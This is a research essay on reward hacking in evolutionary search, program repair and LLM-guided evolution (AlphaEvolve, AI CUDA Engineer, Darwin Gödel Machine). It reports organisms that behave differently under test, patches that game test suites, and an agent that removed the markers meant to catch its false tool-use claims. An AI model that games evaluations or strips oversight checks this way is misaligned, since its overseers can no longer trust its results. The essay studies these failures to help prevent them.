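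Sims ran into two bugs of this kind. Some of his swimming creatures twitched small body parts so fast that errors in the numerical integration propelled them through the water, and some of his jumping creatures knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered a fault that threw them into the air. After he patched the simulator, creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed its physics. In the video game NERO, released in 2005, players put up walls to train evolving robots to steer around obstacles. During development, the robots evolved a wiggle that carried them straight up the walls by exploiting a little-known bug in the game engine, which the developers had to fix.

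A case from a 1997 student competition at the University of Texas at Austin is harder to classify. The game was five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One evolved player won many games by opening with a move extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their record of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game. This was a hack if the goal was to play the game well, but not if the goal was to win the competition.

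### Regularities in the test

Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune (2015) studied how neural networks can learn new things without forgetting old ones. They evolved networks that had to learn during their lifetimes which objects were safe to eat. Each object appeared several times, and eating it brought a reward or a punishment. The researchers randomly changed which objects were edible in every generation, so that evolution could not build the answer into the genome. Some of the best networks still had almost no connections and ignored most of their input. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could score highly by eating every second object, whatever it was. The researchers fixed this by randomizing the order of the objects.

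This experiment was never meant to produce a mushroom classifier, although Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed The System* (2018) retells it as the story of an AI that was trained to identify toxic and edible mushrooms and ended up unreliable in the real world. An object that was poisonous in one generation could be food in the next, and Lehman and colleagues describe no use of the networks outside the experiment.

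Charles Ofria wanted to study how digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves, evolve robustness to mutation. Organisms that performed certain computational tasks ran faster and so replicated faster, which complicated the study. To hold replication rates constant, Ofria had the system pause after every mutation, measure the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and delete the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

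Replication rates stayed flat at first, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. These organisms passed the test and then replicated quickly outside it. He changed the test inputs to match the random inputs of the main environment, which helped but did not stop the rise. Some organisms now sometimes skipped the tasks that sped up their replication. An organism that performed these tasks half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could still replicate faster afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and deleting, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

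These organisms did not need to be aware of a test to do what popular accounts call playing dead. Ofria's filter deleted mutants that replicated faster in the test environment, but faster replication elsewhere still left more descendants. Selection therefore favoured organisms that were slow in the test and fast everywhere else. The case is also unusual because the experiment had no explicit fitness function. The filter used the measured replication rate as a proxy, and the pressure against that proxy came from replication itself.

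### Strange solutions that are not hacks

Some of the 11 stories do not fit the definition of reward hacking. In one, researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper and searched for ways to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. They expected the arm to push the box clumsily, but the search found ways to strike the box so that it forced the gripper open and lodged inside. This got around the disabled gripper, but the arm did move the box. In another, from 1996, a robot arm had to reach a target in mid-air, and a bug had disabled its main motor. The evolved controller repeatedly swung the elbow away from the target and whipped it back, turning the whole robot by inertia until the arm reached the target.

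A solution that looks like a hack can also turn out to be correct. Babak Hodjat evolved sets of rules for forwarding a chosen input signal, and some sets seemed to him to have too few rules to work. He tested one on every possible case, expecting to find a bug in the fitness calculation, but it passed them all. The order in which the software evaluated the rules supplied part of the logic, so fewer rules were needed.

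Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light and expected them to steer smoothly, like a well-known hand-built design. Many robots spun their way there instead. Watson and Ficici found that this was because spinning took up a very large part of the space of possible genomes, while the smooth design needed a delicate balance and took up a tiny part. The spinning robots were also less likely to get stuck in corners, so nothing had gone wrong. Exploits may turn up so readily for a similar reason, since far more genomes probably produce a tall body that falls over than a body that walks.

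Over many generations, programs evolved by genetic programming also fill up with junk code that has no effect on what they do. This characteristic failure involves no loophole in the fitness function. Random changes to a program usually make it worse, and a program that is mostly junk is more likely to pass on its working parts intact. Its offspring therefore do better on average, although the junk adds nothing to its own score. The programs become slow to run and, eventually, hard to improve. The failure depends on random mutation and recombination, so it probably has no close counterpart in RL.

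### Evolved circuits

Experiments on physical circuits remove the simulator as a source of error. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson evolved the connections of a field-programmable gate array, a chip that users can rewire after manufacture, to distinguish a high-frequency square wave from a lower-frequency one. After 5,000 generations the circuit did so perfectly, according to Lehman and colleagues. However, it worked only at the laboratory's temperature and depended on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip. Performance got worse when Thompson disabled elements that had no connection to the main circuit, so they were apparently contributing through some electromagnetic coupling.

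Lehman and colleagues count the circuit as a valid solution. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list maintained by the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna, counts it as specification gaming. Either can be right, depending on the true goal. The circuit did distinguish the signals on Thompson's chip in his laboratory, so it was a valid solution if that was all he wanted. If an engineer wanted a design to put on other chips, it would be a hack, because the fitness function never tested it on a second chip or at a second temperature.

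The evolved radio that Amodei and colleagues cited is a clearer failure. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who described it in 2002, wanted an oscillator, a circuit that generates its own regular signal. The output looked right, but the circuit was picking up the signal from neighbouring computers and would presumably have stopped working away from them. Using real hardware avoids simulation bugs, but a search can still exploit accidental features of the laboratory.

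### A million points in Q*bert

In the Atari game Q*bert, the player's character hops between platforms, avoids enemies and collects points. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained neural networks with about 1.7 million parameters to play it and seven other Atari games, using a very simple evolution strategy from the 1970s. In each round, the algorithm made 798 noisy copies of a network, ran each copy for one game, and moved the network towards a weighted average of the 50 best. The fitness function was the game score.

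This produced two exploits. In one, the character collects some points, waits for an enemy to come close and jumps off the platform. The enemy follows and dies, which earns points, and the cycle repeats. Chrabaszcz and colleagues explain that the character loses a life each time but scores enough to earn another. Lehman and colleagues instead attribute the cycle to a known bug that stops the game from counting the lost life. If the first explanation is right, the exploit involves no bug, because the game's rules together allow the character to keep scoring by repeating the cycle endlessly.

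The other exploit used a bug that nobody had reported. The character completes the first level and then hops around, apparently at random. The game does not move on to the second level, the platforms blink, and the score climbs to nearly a million. The game's original developers did not know of the bug either, although they had worked on a different version.

The exploit was not reliable. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained three networks on Q*bert and tested each in 30 games with slightly different starts. The networks averaged 263,242, about 16,673 and about 5,137. The best network scored low in 22 of its 30 games, so the other eight must account for almost all of its average. The researchers also trained three networks with OpenAI's slope-estimating evolution strategy, and the best of these averaged 12,775. Three runs of each algorithm are too few to conclude that the simpler one is better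 at finding bugs.

Deep RL was the usual approach to these games, and the earlier Q*bert record, which Lehman and colleagues put at around 24,000 points, presumably belonged to an RL agent. Neither paper mentions an RL agent finding the million-point bug. This may have as much to do with the training set-up as with the optimiser. Unlike Chrabaszcz and colleagues, RL researchers sometimes clip rewards, so that a large gain counts no more than a small one. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also let each training game continue after a lost life; otherwise evolution could not have favoured the repeated suicides.

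RL agents have found similar exploits in other Atari games. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, an agent playing Road Runner killed itself at the end of the first level to avoid losing in the second, and an agent playing Elevator Action stayed on the first floor and repeatedly killed the same enemy for small rewards.

The researchers were testing whether a basic evolution strategy could get high scores, and it did. They presented the Q*bert exploits as a success, so no one repaired them. The exploits count as reward hacking only if the true goal was to play Q*bert as its designers intended.

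### Counting the entries in Krakovna's list

A copy of Krakovna's list from April 2024 contains 62 examples. Judging by their descriptions, 25 come from evolutionary algorithms or simulations of artificial life, 30 from RL or other trained agents, and 7 from something else. The counts are approximate because many descriptions do not name the optimiser. For example, one entry mentions only an "agent" that exploited a learned simulator of a video game, but David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber had trained that agent with an evolution strategy.

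The seven remaining examples include some of the oldest in the list. Eurisko, a program that searched for useful rules of thumb, won a naval war game two years running in the early 1980s by exploiting loopholes in the rules, such as by spending its budget on huge numbers of stationary, defenceless ships. The seven also include CycleGAN, a pair of image-converting networks that had to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back. It hid information about each photograph in the map, invisibly to people, and used it to reconstruct the photograph. Only one of the 62 entries concerns a language model, and that model's developers had used RL.

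The list records what people noticed, enjoyed and sent in, so its 25 evolutionary entries out of 62 don't show that evolution is nearly as prone to hacking as RL. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a forum post about the list, mentions that public attention had brought a number of new submissions. The 25 entries are not independent of the main collection either, since the list credits 14 of them to Lehman and colleagues, whose article also covers Thompson's circuit and both Q*bert exploits.

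That leaves eight new cases, three of them from academic papers. One is the evolved radio. In another, from 2008, Christoph Salge and colleagues evolved players for a strategy game in which losing made a player more likely to be eliminated, and several players evolved ways to crash the game. The third, from 1994, is an artificial-life simulation in which giving birth used no energy, and one species lived mostly by mating and eating its young. The other five cases come from two online videos, two blogs and a comment on the website Hacker News. The comment describes a genetic algorithm that was supposed to classify images but inferred the labels from where the files were stored on the hard drive. This is plausible, but a single comment is weak evidence that it happened.

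### From occurrence to frequency

The better-documented cases, well over a dozen, are strong evidence that reward hacking occurs in evolutionary algorithms without any RL algorithm. Named researchers reported them and, in most cases, identified the exact mechanism. The repairs support these diagnoses because they work as small experiments. For example, Ellefsen and colleagues thought that their networks relied on the alternating order, and randomising the order solved the problem.

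These case reports do not show how often reward hacking happens. The organisers of the main collection asked for surprising stories and published about the best third, which favours amusing cases over typical ones. Lehman and colleagues also describe researchers' habit of fixing a loophole and leaving it out of the paper, which leads to undercounting. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

Lehman and colleagues say that a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises them, but they don't say what share of runs it affects. They suggest a survey of practitioners as future work, though this would rely on self-reports and measure how often researchers are surprised. The individual stories include only partial information about frequency, such as Krcah's "occasional" towers or the eight Q*bert games out of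 30.

The anecdotes also include only the hacks that someone detected. Feldt became suspicious because his results were too good, and Krcah because his creatures' scores had jumped nearly tenfold. If a hack raised the score by only 5% and looked sensible on screen, researchers might publish it as a modest success. To find such hacks, they have to retest evolved solutions on something the search did not optimise.

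## Re-testing evolved programs and robots against the true goal

Researchers in automated program repair have done this re-testing on a large scale. Anyone can run a published patch on new inputs, so researchers can count how many evolved repairs pass the original tests without fixing the bug.

### How GenProg works

GenProg, which Westley Weimer, ThanhVu Nguyen, Claire Le Goues and Stephanie Forrest introduced in 2009, repairs C programs by genetic programming. A user supplies a faulty program and a suite of tests, at least one of which fails because of the bug. GenProg runs the tests to find which statements the failing ones execute, and concentrates its changes there. It then creates a population of random patches, each a list of edits. An edit can delete code or copy it from elsewhere in the program, but GenProg never writes new code. This can work because programmers often repeat similar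 logic and may have got it right elsewhere.

The fitness function is a weighted count of the tests that the patched program passes. The search then proceeds like any other genetic programming until a patch passes every test or time runs out. Passing the tests is the proxy, and the true goal is a program that does what its developers intended. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, recall that relying on tests alone was controversial at the time but later became standard. It also seemed to work very well. In 2012, GenProg's developers reported repairing 55 of 105 defects in large open-source programs.

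### Passing the tests without a repair

Some patches exploited the tests in ways that were obvious to anyone who read them. When MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked only that the output was in sorted order. GenProg's patch made the program always return an empty list, which passed because an empty list counts as sorted.

*Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, a keynote talk by Weimer (2013), described this case and several others. In one, the tests compared a program's output with a file that held the correct answers. An evolved program deleted the answer file and produced no output, so there was no difference to penalise. According to Lehman and colleagues, the other candidates then got perfect scores too, although they were still broken. In another case, the experimenters limited processor time to catch infinite loops,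 and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which used no processor time.

Weimer suggested that test writers ask whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass. Those questions would not have exposed the gap in the tests from his first example. A small web server had a security hole in its code for POST requests, which browsers use to submit data. The five tests covered only other requests, such as those for pages, and GenProg closed the hole by removing POST altogether. After the researchers added a sixth test, GenProg produced a good repair.

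### An audit of published patches

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) measured how common such patches were. They took patches that the developers of three repair tools had reported as successes. The tools were GenProg, RSRepair, which tries random patches, and AE, which searches in a fixed order. The researchers applied each patch, recompiled the program, reran its tests and compared the outputs with the correct ones. They then examined every patch that passed this check and judged whether it fixed the defect. For each patch they called incorrect, they had a test that exposed the fault, writing a new one if necessary.

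| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches examined | 414 | 120 | 54 |
| Patches with correct output on all their own tests | 110 | 44 | 27 |
| Patches that fixed the defect | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Defects reported as repaired | 55 | 24 | 54 |
| Defects with a correct patch | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Nearly 99% of the GenProg patches were wrong. GenProg ran repeatedly on each defect and could produce much the same bad patch several times, so it is fairer to count by defect, but even then 53 of the 55 reported repairs were wrong.

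Most of the wrong patches, 304 of them, failed their own tests, but GenProg accepted them because of errors in the evaluator. For libtiff, a library that handles image files, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program reported a normal exit, not that its output was correct. For PHP, a programming language, the test harness used the patched version of PHP to run the script that reported the results. If a patch made PHP crash, the harness could record the crash as a pass. Qi and colleagues call this kind of check a "weak proxy".

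The other 105 wrong patches did pass, but the tests checked too little. Of the 110 GenProg patches that passed, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion of functionality, such as removing a block of code or returning early from a function. Typically, one test triggered a bug in a feature that no other test used, so removing the feature stopped the failure. In libtiff, the bug came from a faulty check for oversized numbers, and the patches removed the check, which reopened a security hole that let a remote attacker run code. Patches for gzip, a compression tool, left it unable to decompress ordinary files.

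Deleting code is sometimes the correct fix. One of the two defects that GenProg actually repaired was in a PHP function that compares parts of strings. The developers had fixed it by removing an if statement, according to *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (2020), and GenProg's patch had the same effect.

Qi and colleagues also tried to repair the proxy by correcting the evaluator and adding tests that the bad patches failed. They then reran GenProg on each defect for which it had produced a wrong patch. It produced 13 new patches for two of the defects, all of them wrong. After they added tests to catch those too, GenProg produced no patches.

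One likely reason is that GenProg could not reach the correct repairs. The search space of a later tool, SPR, contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg's contained them for only three of those 20. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) suggests that GenProg, RSRepair and AE could never have generated correct patches for many of the defects they appeared to fix. If a search cannot reach a correct repair, any patch that passes the tests must be a hack. The 53 out of 55 therefore reflects GenProg's limited abilities as well as its weak tests. It also excludes searches that reported failure, which involved no hacking.

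GenProg's creators have replied to audits in general that the usual standard, comparison with the developers' patch, is probably too strict. Le Goues and colleagues cite a patch for OpenLDAP, a directory server, that removed a faulty loop. Unlike the official fix, it limited request tags to 127, but the software defines only 30. In another case, GenProg closed a security hole in PHP but disabled the replacement of single characters in strings. When the researchers replayed about 12,000 past requests to a web server, the share whose output changed was not statistically different from zero.

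This is a fair point about how much harm a wrong patch does, but it is a weaker objection to the 2015 audit, because Qi and colleagues could identify an input on which each rejected patch failed. Ordinary users might never send that input, but an attacker trying to exploit an image library could.

### How little search it takes

Because almost all the passing patches were deletions, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only make deletions. It forces an if condition to be always true or always false, inserts an early return, or removes a statement. It goes through up to 500 suspicious statements in a fixed order and accepts a patch that passes all the tests. Kali uses no population or mutation, and it scores patches only as pass or fail.

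With the evaluator corrected, Kali, which only deletes code, found passing patches for 27 of the same 105 defects and correct ones for three. GenProg's published patches, which came from a more elaborate search, passed for 18 defects and were correct for two.

A 2014 comparison with random search had already suggested this. RSRepair's developers reported that their tool, which searches at random, needed fewer candidate patches and fewer test runs than GenProg on 23 of 24 defects. Some of that advantage may come from other differences, since RSRepair limits each patch to one edit and runs the most informative tests first. But Qi and colleagues identify a good reason for evolution to do badly here. Most of the defects had just one failing test, and the unpatched program already passed all the others. Fitness could improve only by that one test, so a half-finished repair scored no better than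 no repair. Without partial progress to select for, a genetic search easily turns into a random one.

Gaming a weak test suite therefore takes very little optimisation. For each defect that Kali patched, its search space held fewer than 1,700 candidates and at least one of them passed, so someone could find these patches by trying deletions until the tests passed. That rate of more than one in 1,700 is not far from the one-in-1,000 rate of exploits in the earlier numerical example.

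This supports the claim that reward hacking does not need RL, but it also means the audit provides little evidence about evolution in particular. Most of GenProg's bad patches would probably have turned up under any method that tried enough edits. Semantics-based repair tools analyse a program's logic to work out what the replacement code must compute for the tests to pass, rather than searching by trial and error. Lo, Le Goues and colleagues found that these tools also produce patches that pass the given tests but are not correct in general.

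Kali has since become useful as a check on the proxy, because a test suite needs work if deleting code is enough to pass it. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018) reimplements Kali for Java and describes it as "clearly not" a repair technique but a suitable way to detect weak test suites.

### Held-out tests on student programs

Qi and colleagues had to judge each patch individually. In the same year, Smith, Barr and colleagues avoided this in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* by using two test suites. One guides the repair, and the other, which the repair tool has no access to, scores the result.

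The researchers collected 998 faulty versions of six small C programs that students had written for an introductory course. One assignment was to find the median of three numbers, and the instructor's solutions to the six assignments were 13 to 24 lines long. The instructor wrote one test suite from the specification. A second suite exercises every branch of a reference solution, and KLEE, an automatic test generator, produced most of its tests.

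In the main experiment, GenProg and RSRepair (under its earlier name, TrpAutoRepair) tried to repair 778 of the programs using all or part of the instructor's suite. Each tool made 62,240 attempts, with 20 random seeds for each combination of program and tests. GenProg found a patch that passed all the tests guiding the repair in 25.9% of its attempts, and RSRepair did so in 31.1%. The median patch from either tool passed 75% of the held-out tests, and the means were 68.7% for GenProg and 72.1% for RSRepair.

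Many of the faulty programs already did fairly well before the repair, so a score of 75% may not be an improvement. When a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were about as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them.

Smith and colleagues also varied the proxy, the tests that guided the repair. Patches did better on held-out tests when the tools had used more of the instructor's suite, but the relationship was not strong. Later work on larger Java programs found that higher coverage made almost no difference. The source of the tests mattered more. When the generated tests guided the repair and the instructor's tests were held out, the patches did much worse on the instructor's tests.

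The students worked against the same proxy as the tools. They could submit as often as they liked, but learned only how many of the instructor's tests each version passed, which also determined their grade. Their final programs overfitted too, and the tools, which search randomly, did no worse than the students.

The programs are tiny and their authors were beginners, so the 75% figure can't be assumed to hold for software in general. The experiment's strength is that it fixed the rules in advance and counted every attempt, which was not possible with the anecdotes or the audit of published patches.

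### Is this only overfitting?

Smith and colleagues call the failure overfitting, a familiar problem in statistics and machine learning in which a model matches the examples used to build it but does worse on new ones. A sceptic could say that these patches are ordinary overfitting and that "reward hacking" is just a more dramatic name for it.

Some of them are both. To see where the two ideas separate, let $\hat F(p)$ be a program's score on the tests used in the search, and $F(p)$ the score it would get on an unlimited supply of tests of the same kind, run by the same evaluator. Let $V(p)$ be its true value on the same scale. Then

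$$\hat F(p) - V(p) = \left[\hat F(p) - F(p)\right] + \left[F(p) - V(p)\right].$$

The first bracket is overfitting to the limited sample of tests used in the search, and it shrinks as the sample grows. The second bracket is the gap between what the evaluator measures and what the designer wants, and adding more tests of the same kind doesn't change it.

The empty list is a reward hack without overfitting, since it would pass a million tests that check only for sorted order. So is a version of PHP that crashes, if the harness counts crashes as passes. A held-out set would not expose either hack if it used the same check. Smith and colleagues' second suite would have caught the empty list because it checked the program's answers.

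The patches that removed untested features belong mostly in the first category. They are reward hacks, and they also overfit because they exploited a limited sample of tests. They do not quite match the statistical idea of overfitting, because developers do not choose tests at random from everything users might do and may leave out an entire feature no matter how many tests they write.

Some overfitting is too mild to count as reward hacking, because the goal is largely achieved even though the score is somewhat inflated. A patch might fix the bug but mishandle one unusual input, or a credit-scoring formula might pick up a few chance patterns in old data and still predict new defaults quite well. Some of the patches that failed a quarter of Smith and colleagues' held-out tests were probably like this, so their failure rate doesn't measure how often reward hacking occurred.

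A failure described as overfitting may therefore still be a reward hack. It is more useful to ask what would fix the failure. A larger sample of tests can fix overfitting, but the empty-list failure requires a different test.

### The reality gap in robotics

Researchers usually evolve robot controllers in a simulator, which is faster and avoids damaging hardware, and then load the best ones onto a real robot. The controllers often perform worse there, a loss called the *reality gap*. The simulator is the evaluator, so the gap falls under the second bracket, and running more trials in the same simulator will not reveal it.

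Performance can drop on re-testing for two reasons. One is reward hacking, where the search exploited an error in the simulator, as when Cheney's soft robots gained energy by sinking into the ground. This performance disappears once the error is removed. The other is a failure to generalise, where the controller found a legitimate way to walk but tuned it closely to the simulated floor. It stumbles on a slightly rougher floor, and would also stumble in the simulator if someone changed the friction, but it may still achieve most of the goal.

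In 1995, Nick Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey showed that the gap is not inevitable. They built a careful simulation of the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot, and used it to evolve neural networks that avoided obstacles or sought light. They varied the amount of random noise in the simulation and then tested the networks on the real robot. The match between simulated and real behaviour depended on the amount of noise, and was very good when that amount was realistic. Jakobi later developed this into a general method of randomly varying every simulator feature that has no reliable basis in reality, so that evolution cannot depend on it. This protects against both causes of loss, provided the designer knows which features are unreliable.

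In 2013, Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux proposed that the fittest controllers in simulation are often those that exploit badly modelled physics, so fitness in simulation conflicts with how well a controller transfers to the real robot. If so, searching harder in the same simulator can make the real robot perform worse, as the theory of rare exploits predicts.

Their remedy was to make transfer a second objective. During the evolutionary run, they tried a few controllers on the physical robot and measured how far its behaviour departed from the simulation. From these trials they built a model that predicted the discrepancy for the other candidates, and the algorithm selected for both high fitness and a small predicted discrepancy. They tested this on a wheeled robot that had to navigate and a four-legged robot that had to walk. In both cases, about ten trials on the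 real robot were enough to find controllers that performed and transferred well.

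## Evolutionary search in which a language model proposes the changes

GenProg and the robot experiments varied their candidates at random. In a newer kind of evolutionary algorithm, a large language model writes each new candidate, and the rest of the cycle is much the same. Researchers use these algorithms to look for faster software and new mathematical constructions, and they have reported many reward hacks.

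### How AlphaEvolve works

The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025). A user supplies a problem statement in ordinary language, an initial program (usually a naive solution), and an evaluator written in code. If the problem is to find the largest graph with some property, the evaluator might run the program to get a graph, check that it has the property, and return its size. The user also marks which parts of the program AlphaEvolve may change, and AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluator.

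AlphaEvolve keeps a database of earlier programs and their scores. At each step it picks one program as a parent and a few others as inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores and the user's instructions. The language model replies with edits, each giving a passage to find and the text to replace it with. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, runs the evaluator on the new program and adds the result to the database. Programs with better scores are more likely to become parents, but the database also preserves some variety.

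The language model's weights do not change during a run, so no RL takes place. Selection creates the pressure towards high scores by determining which programs the model is given to edit next. The scores in the prompt can also influence the model's edits, which adds some in-context pressure.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the standard method, which dates from 1969. The evaluator for that problem was stricter than some others. It rounded each candidate's numbers to the nearest integer or half-integer, so an approximate algorithm could not pass as an exact one.

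### What AlphaEvolve's users reported

The Google DeepMind study *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 university mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve on their own research problems for three months and created more than 2,300 experiments. The researchers, who interviewed the mathematicians and read their messages to the development team, describe reward hacking as a frequent failure.

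One participant found that the system had created a new type of list and changed what its length meant. Python allows this because an object can define what the standard length function returns. If an evaluator counts the points in a construction by calling this function on a list, a list whose length is always returned as 1,000 will score well whatever it contains. The candidate supplies part of the measurement without changing the evaluator's code. DeepMind staff had earlier seen programs get undeserved high scores by returning a data type the evaluator didn't expect.

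Before each run, a critique agent (a language model with a list of known loopholes) checked the set-up. Bäuerle and colleagues say it was effective at catching common hacks, but hacks still frequently emerged once evolution began. One participant said that often, when they thought the system was doing well, "it was cheating". The mathematicians learned to do a short exploratory run, check the output for hacks, close any loophole they found and start again.

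The study is qualitative and doesn't report a rate of reward hacking. A rate calculated from its 2,300 experiments would be unreliable, because many were restarts of earlier ones. The study is still better evidence of frequency than the collection of anecdotes from digital evolution, because its mathematicians weren't recruited for having a surprising story to tell. It also comes from AlphaEvolve's developer, which had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

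One of the resulting papers, *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026), describes a hack in more detail. It studies a procedure that simplifies the singular points of a geometric shape step by step. To prove that such a procedure always finishes, mathematicians look for a ranking function, a quantity that depends on the shape and falls as the shape gets simpler. In the first few runs, AlphaEvolve's functions exploited signals that change with time, such as the number of components the procedure had added so far. A function based on that count can fall at every step even if the singularity gets no simpler. Bérczi then restricted the function to a fixed set of inputs and checked that identical inputs always produced identical outputs.

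Bérczi also describes AlphaEvolve as a reinforcement learning environment, in which the program is the state, an edit is an action and the score is the reward. This description is about the type of problem, but the optimiser is still evolutionary.

### Checkers that accept near misses

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon". One cause was an evaluator that replaced a condition on infinitely many points with a check on finitely many. If a function has to be positive everywhere and the evaluator tests it at 1,000 points, the function can be negative between them. Another cause was unreliable answers from cheap language models used in some set-ups.

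Terence Tao, one of the four researchers, gives a geometric example in *math discovery at scale* (2025), a blog post about the project. The researchers were looking for polygons in which every vertex is the same distance from four others. The evaluator counted distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision, so AlphaEvolve put many of the points in almost the same place, where the differences between distances were too small for the evaluator to detect.

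Numerical tolerance does less damage when a small adjustment can make the result valid, which is not the case for the polygon with its points piled together. One popular test problem is to pack 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that one open evaluator for this problem allows errors of up to a millionth and another up to a ten-millionth, while AlphaEvolve's allows none. Programs can score slightly higher under the looser checks by letting circles overlap, but shrinking the circles a little makes the packing valid with nearly the same sum of radii.

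The language model may not have had to devise these numerical exploits. Georgiev and colleagues usually had AlphaEvolve evolve programs that search for a construction rather than programs that state one. Each program may try millions of constructions within a time limit, perhaps 100 seconds, and is scored on the best one it finds. If a gap in the evaluator offers the highest score, a sensible search program will therefore find it by ordinary numerical optimisation.

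### Software that skips the work

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary selection to write kernels, the small programs that carry out a neural network's operations on Nvidia's chips. Sakana claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over common PyTorch operations. Outside users soon tested the published kernels and found that one with a claimed speed-up of about 150 times was about three times slower than the original. The system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the check for correct output, apparently by reusing an answer the reference program had left in memory. Sakana acknowledged the error, strengthened the evaluator and revised its claims.

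Other hacks are much simpler. While a language model generates text, it stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a cache, and an eviction policy determines which to discard when memory is short. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), two evolved policies got high scores by discarding nothing. The evaluator had not checked that the number of retained tokens matched the memory budget, so the researchers added that check.

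In a second failure from the same project, the highest-scoring program had altered code that was supposed to be locked. The project used OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. OpenEvolve marks the editable parts of a program but does not enforce those marks when it applies edits. Keeping the candidate separate from the evaluator therefore depends on software that enforces the boundary.

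The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Sakana and academic collaborators presented in 2025, applies a similar loop to a coding agent's own code. The underlying language model stays fixed while the agent rewrites its tools and instructions, and the system keeps an archive of agents that did well on programming tests. The researchers also tried to reduce how often the agent claimed to have run tools that it had not run. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect these false claims, despite instructions to leave them alone.

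### A first measurement of frequency

In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) counted how often reward hacking occurred, though they were mainly interested in how much computing the search methods used. They ran three evolutionary methods on five tasks, using gpt-5-mini, a small commercial model, to propose the changes. Each combination of method and task had 40 runs of 200 steps. To make sure their comparisons were fair, they checked whether the best program from each run had done the task it was meant to do.

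| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs whose best program did this |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling database transactions | Placing 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Planning data broadcasts | Sending no data | 2 of 113 |
| Planning data broadcasts | Misreporting the plan's price | 2 of 113 |
| Serving language models | Answering 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Packing circles | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |
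| Placing points in a triangle | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |

Of the 593 audited runs, 29 (about 5%) ended in a hack. The variation between tasks matters more than the average. The rate ranged from 18% on serving language models to zero on the two geometry problems, whose evaluators validate the output themselves. All the tasks used the same search methods and the same language model, so the difference lies in the tasks and their evaluators.

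A low rate per run can still ruin the final result, because users normally keep the best program from many runs. Only three of the 120 scheduling runs ended in the exploit, but the best program overall used it for two of the three methods. In one of these two cases, evolution appeared to beat independent sampling from the same model by a factor of 5.06. After Oved and colleagues removed the exploit, the factor was 1.02. This fits the theory of rare exploits, with whole runs as the candidates.

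The audit also shows why re-running a program may not be enough to expose a false result. The broadcast simulator calculated a plan's price from network data that the program had submitted, so a plan with false data produced the same low price every time. Oved and colleagues could catch the false data only by comparing the submitted network with the real one.

These counts cover five tasks and only the failures the researchers checked for, so they could omit subtler hacks. When the researchers repeated the scheduling task with a different model, gemini-2.5-flash, none of the 118 winning programs they audited used the exploit. The difference between three and zero is too small to show that this model was less prone to it.

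### What a language model adds to mutation

To change what a list's length means, GenProg would have had to build a new class from code already in the program, override the right function and return an object of that class. None of these changes raises the score on its own, so selection would not have preserved the intermediate steps. A language model can write all three in one edit because ordinary Python code contains many examples of each. More generally, Georgiev and colleagues describe the model's mutations as informed changes to the code, whereas older methods might flip characters at random.

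But many of the reported exploits require no such knowledge. A program that schedules three transactions out of 300 or keeps the whole cache leaves out the difficult part of the task, as most of GenProg's bad patches did. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes a similar exploit that a blind search could easily have found too. The task was to balance the load between processors for large models that divide their work among many sub-networks called experts, and one program did so by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts.

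The size of the edits a model is allowed to make also seems to affect reward hacking. *Let the Barbarians In* reports that hacks became significantly more frequent and more subtle when the model could rewrite a whole file than when it could make only limited edits. It recommends moving any code that does not need to evolve to where the model cannot edit it.

### Whether knowing the goal helps

The tests were GenProg's only information about what the programmer wanted. AlphaEvolve's language model is given a description of the problem, which it could use to avoid proposing programs that obviously defeat the problem's purpose. This may prevent many hacks, but nobody knows how many, because none of these studies compares hack rates with and without a description.

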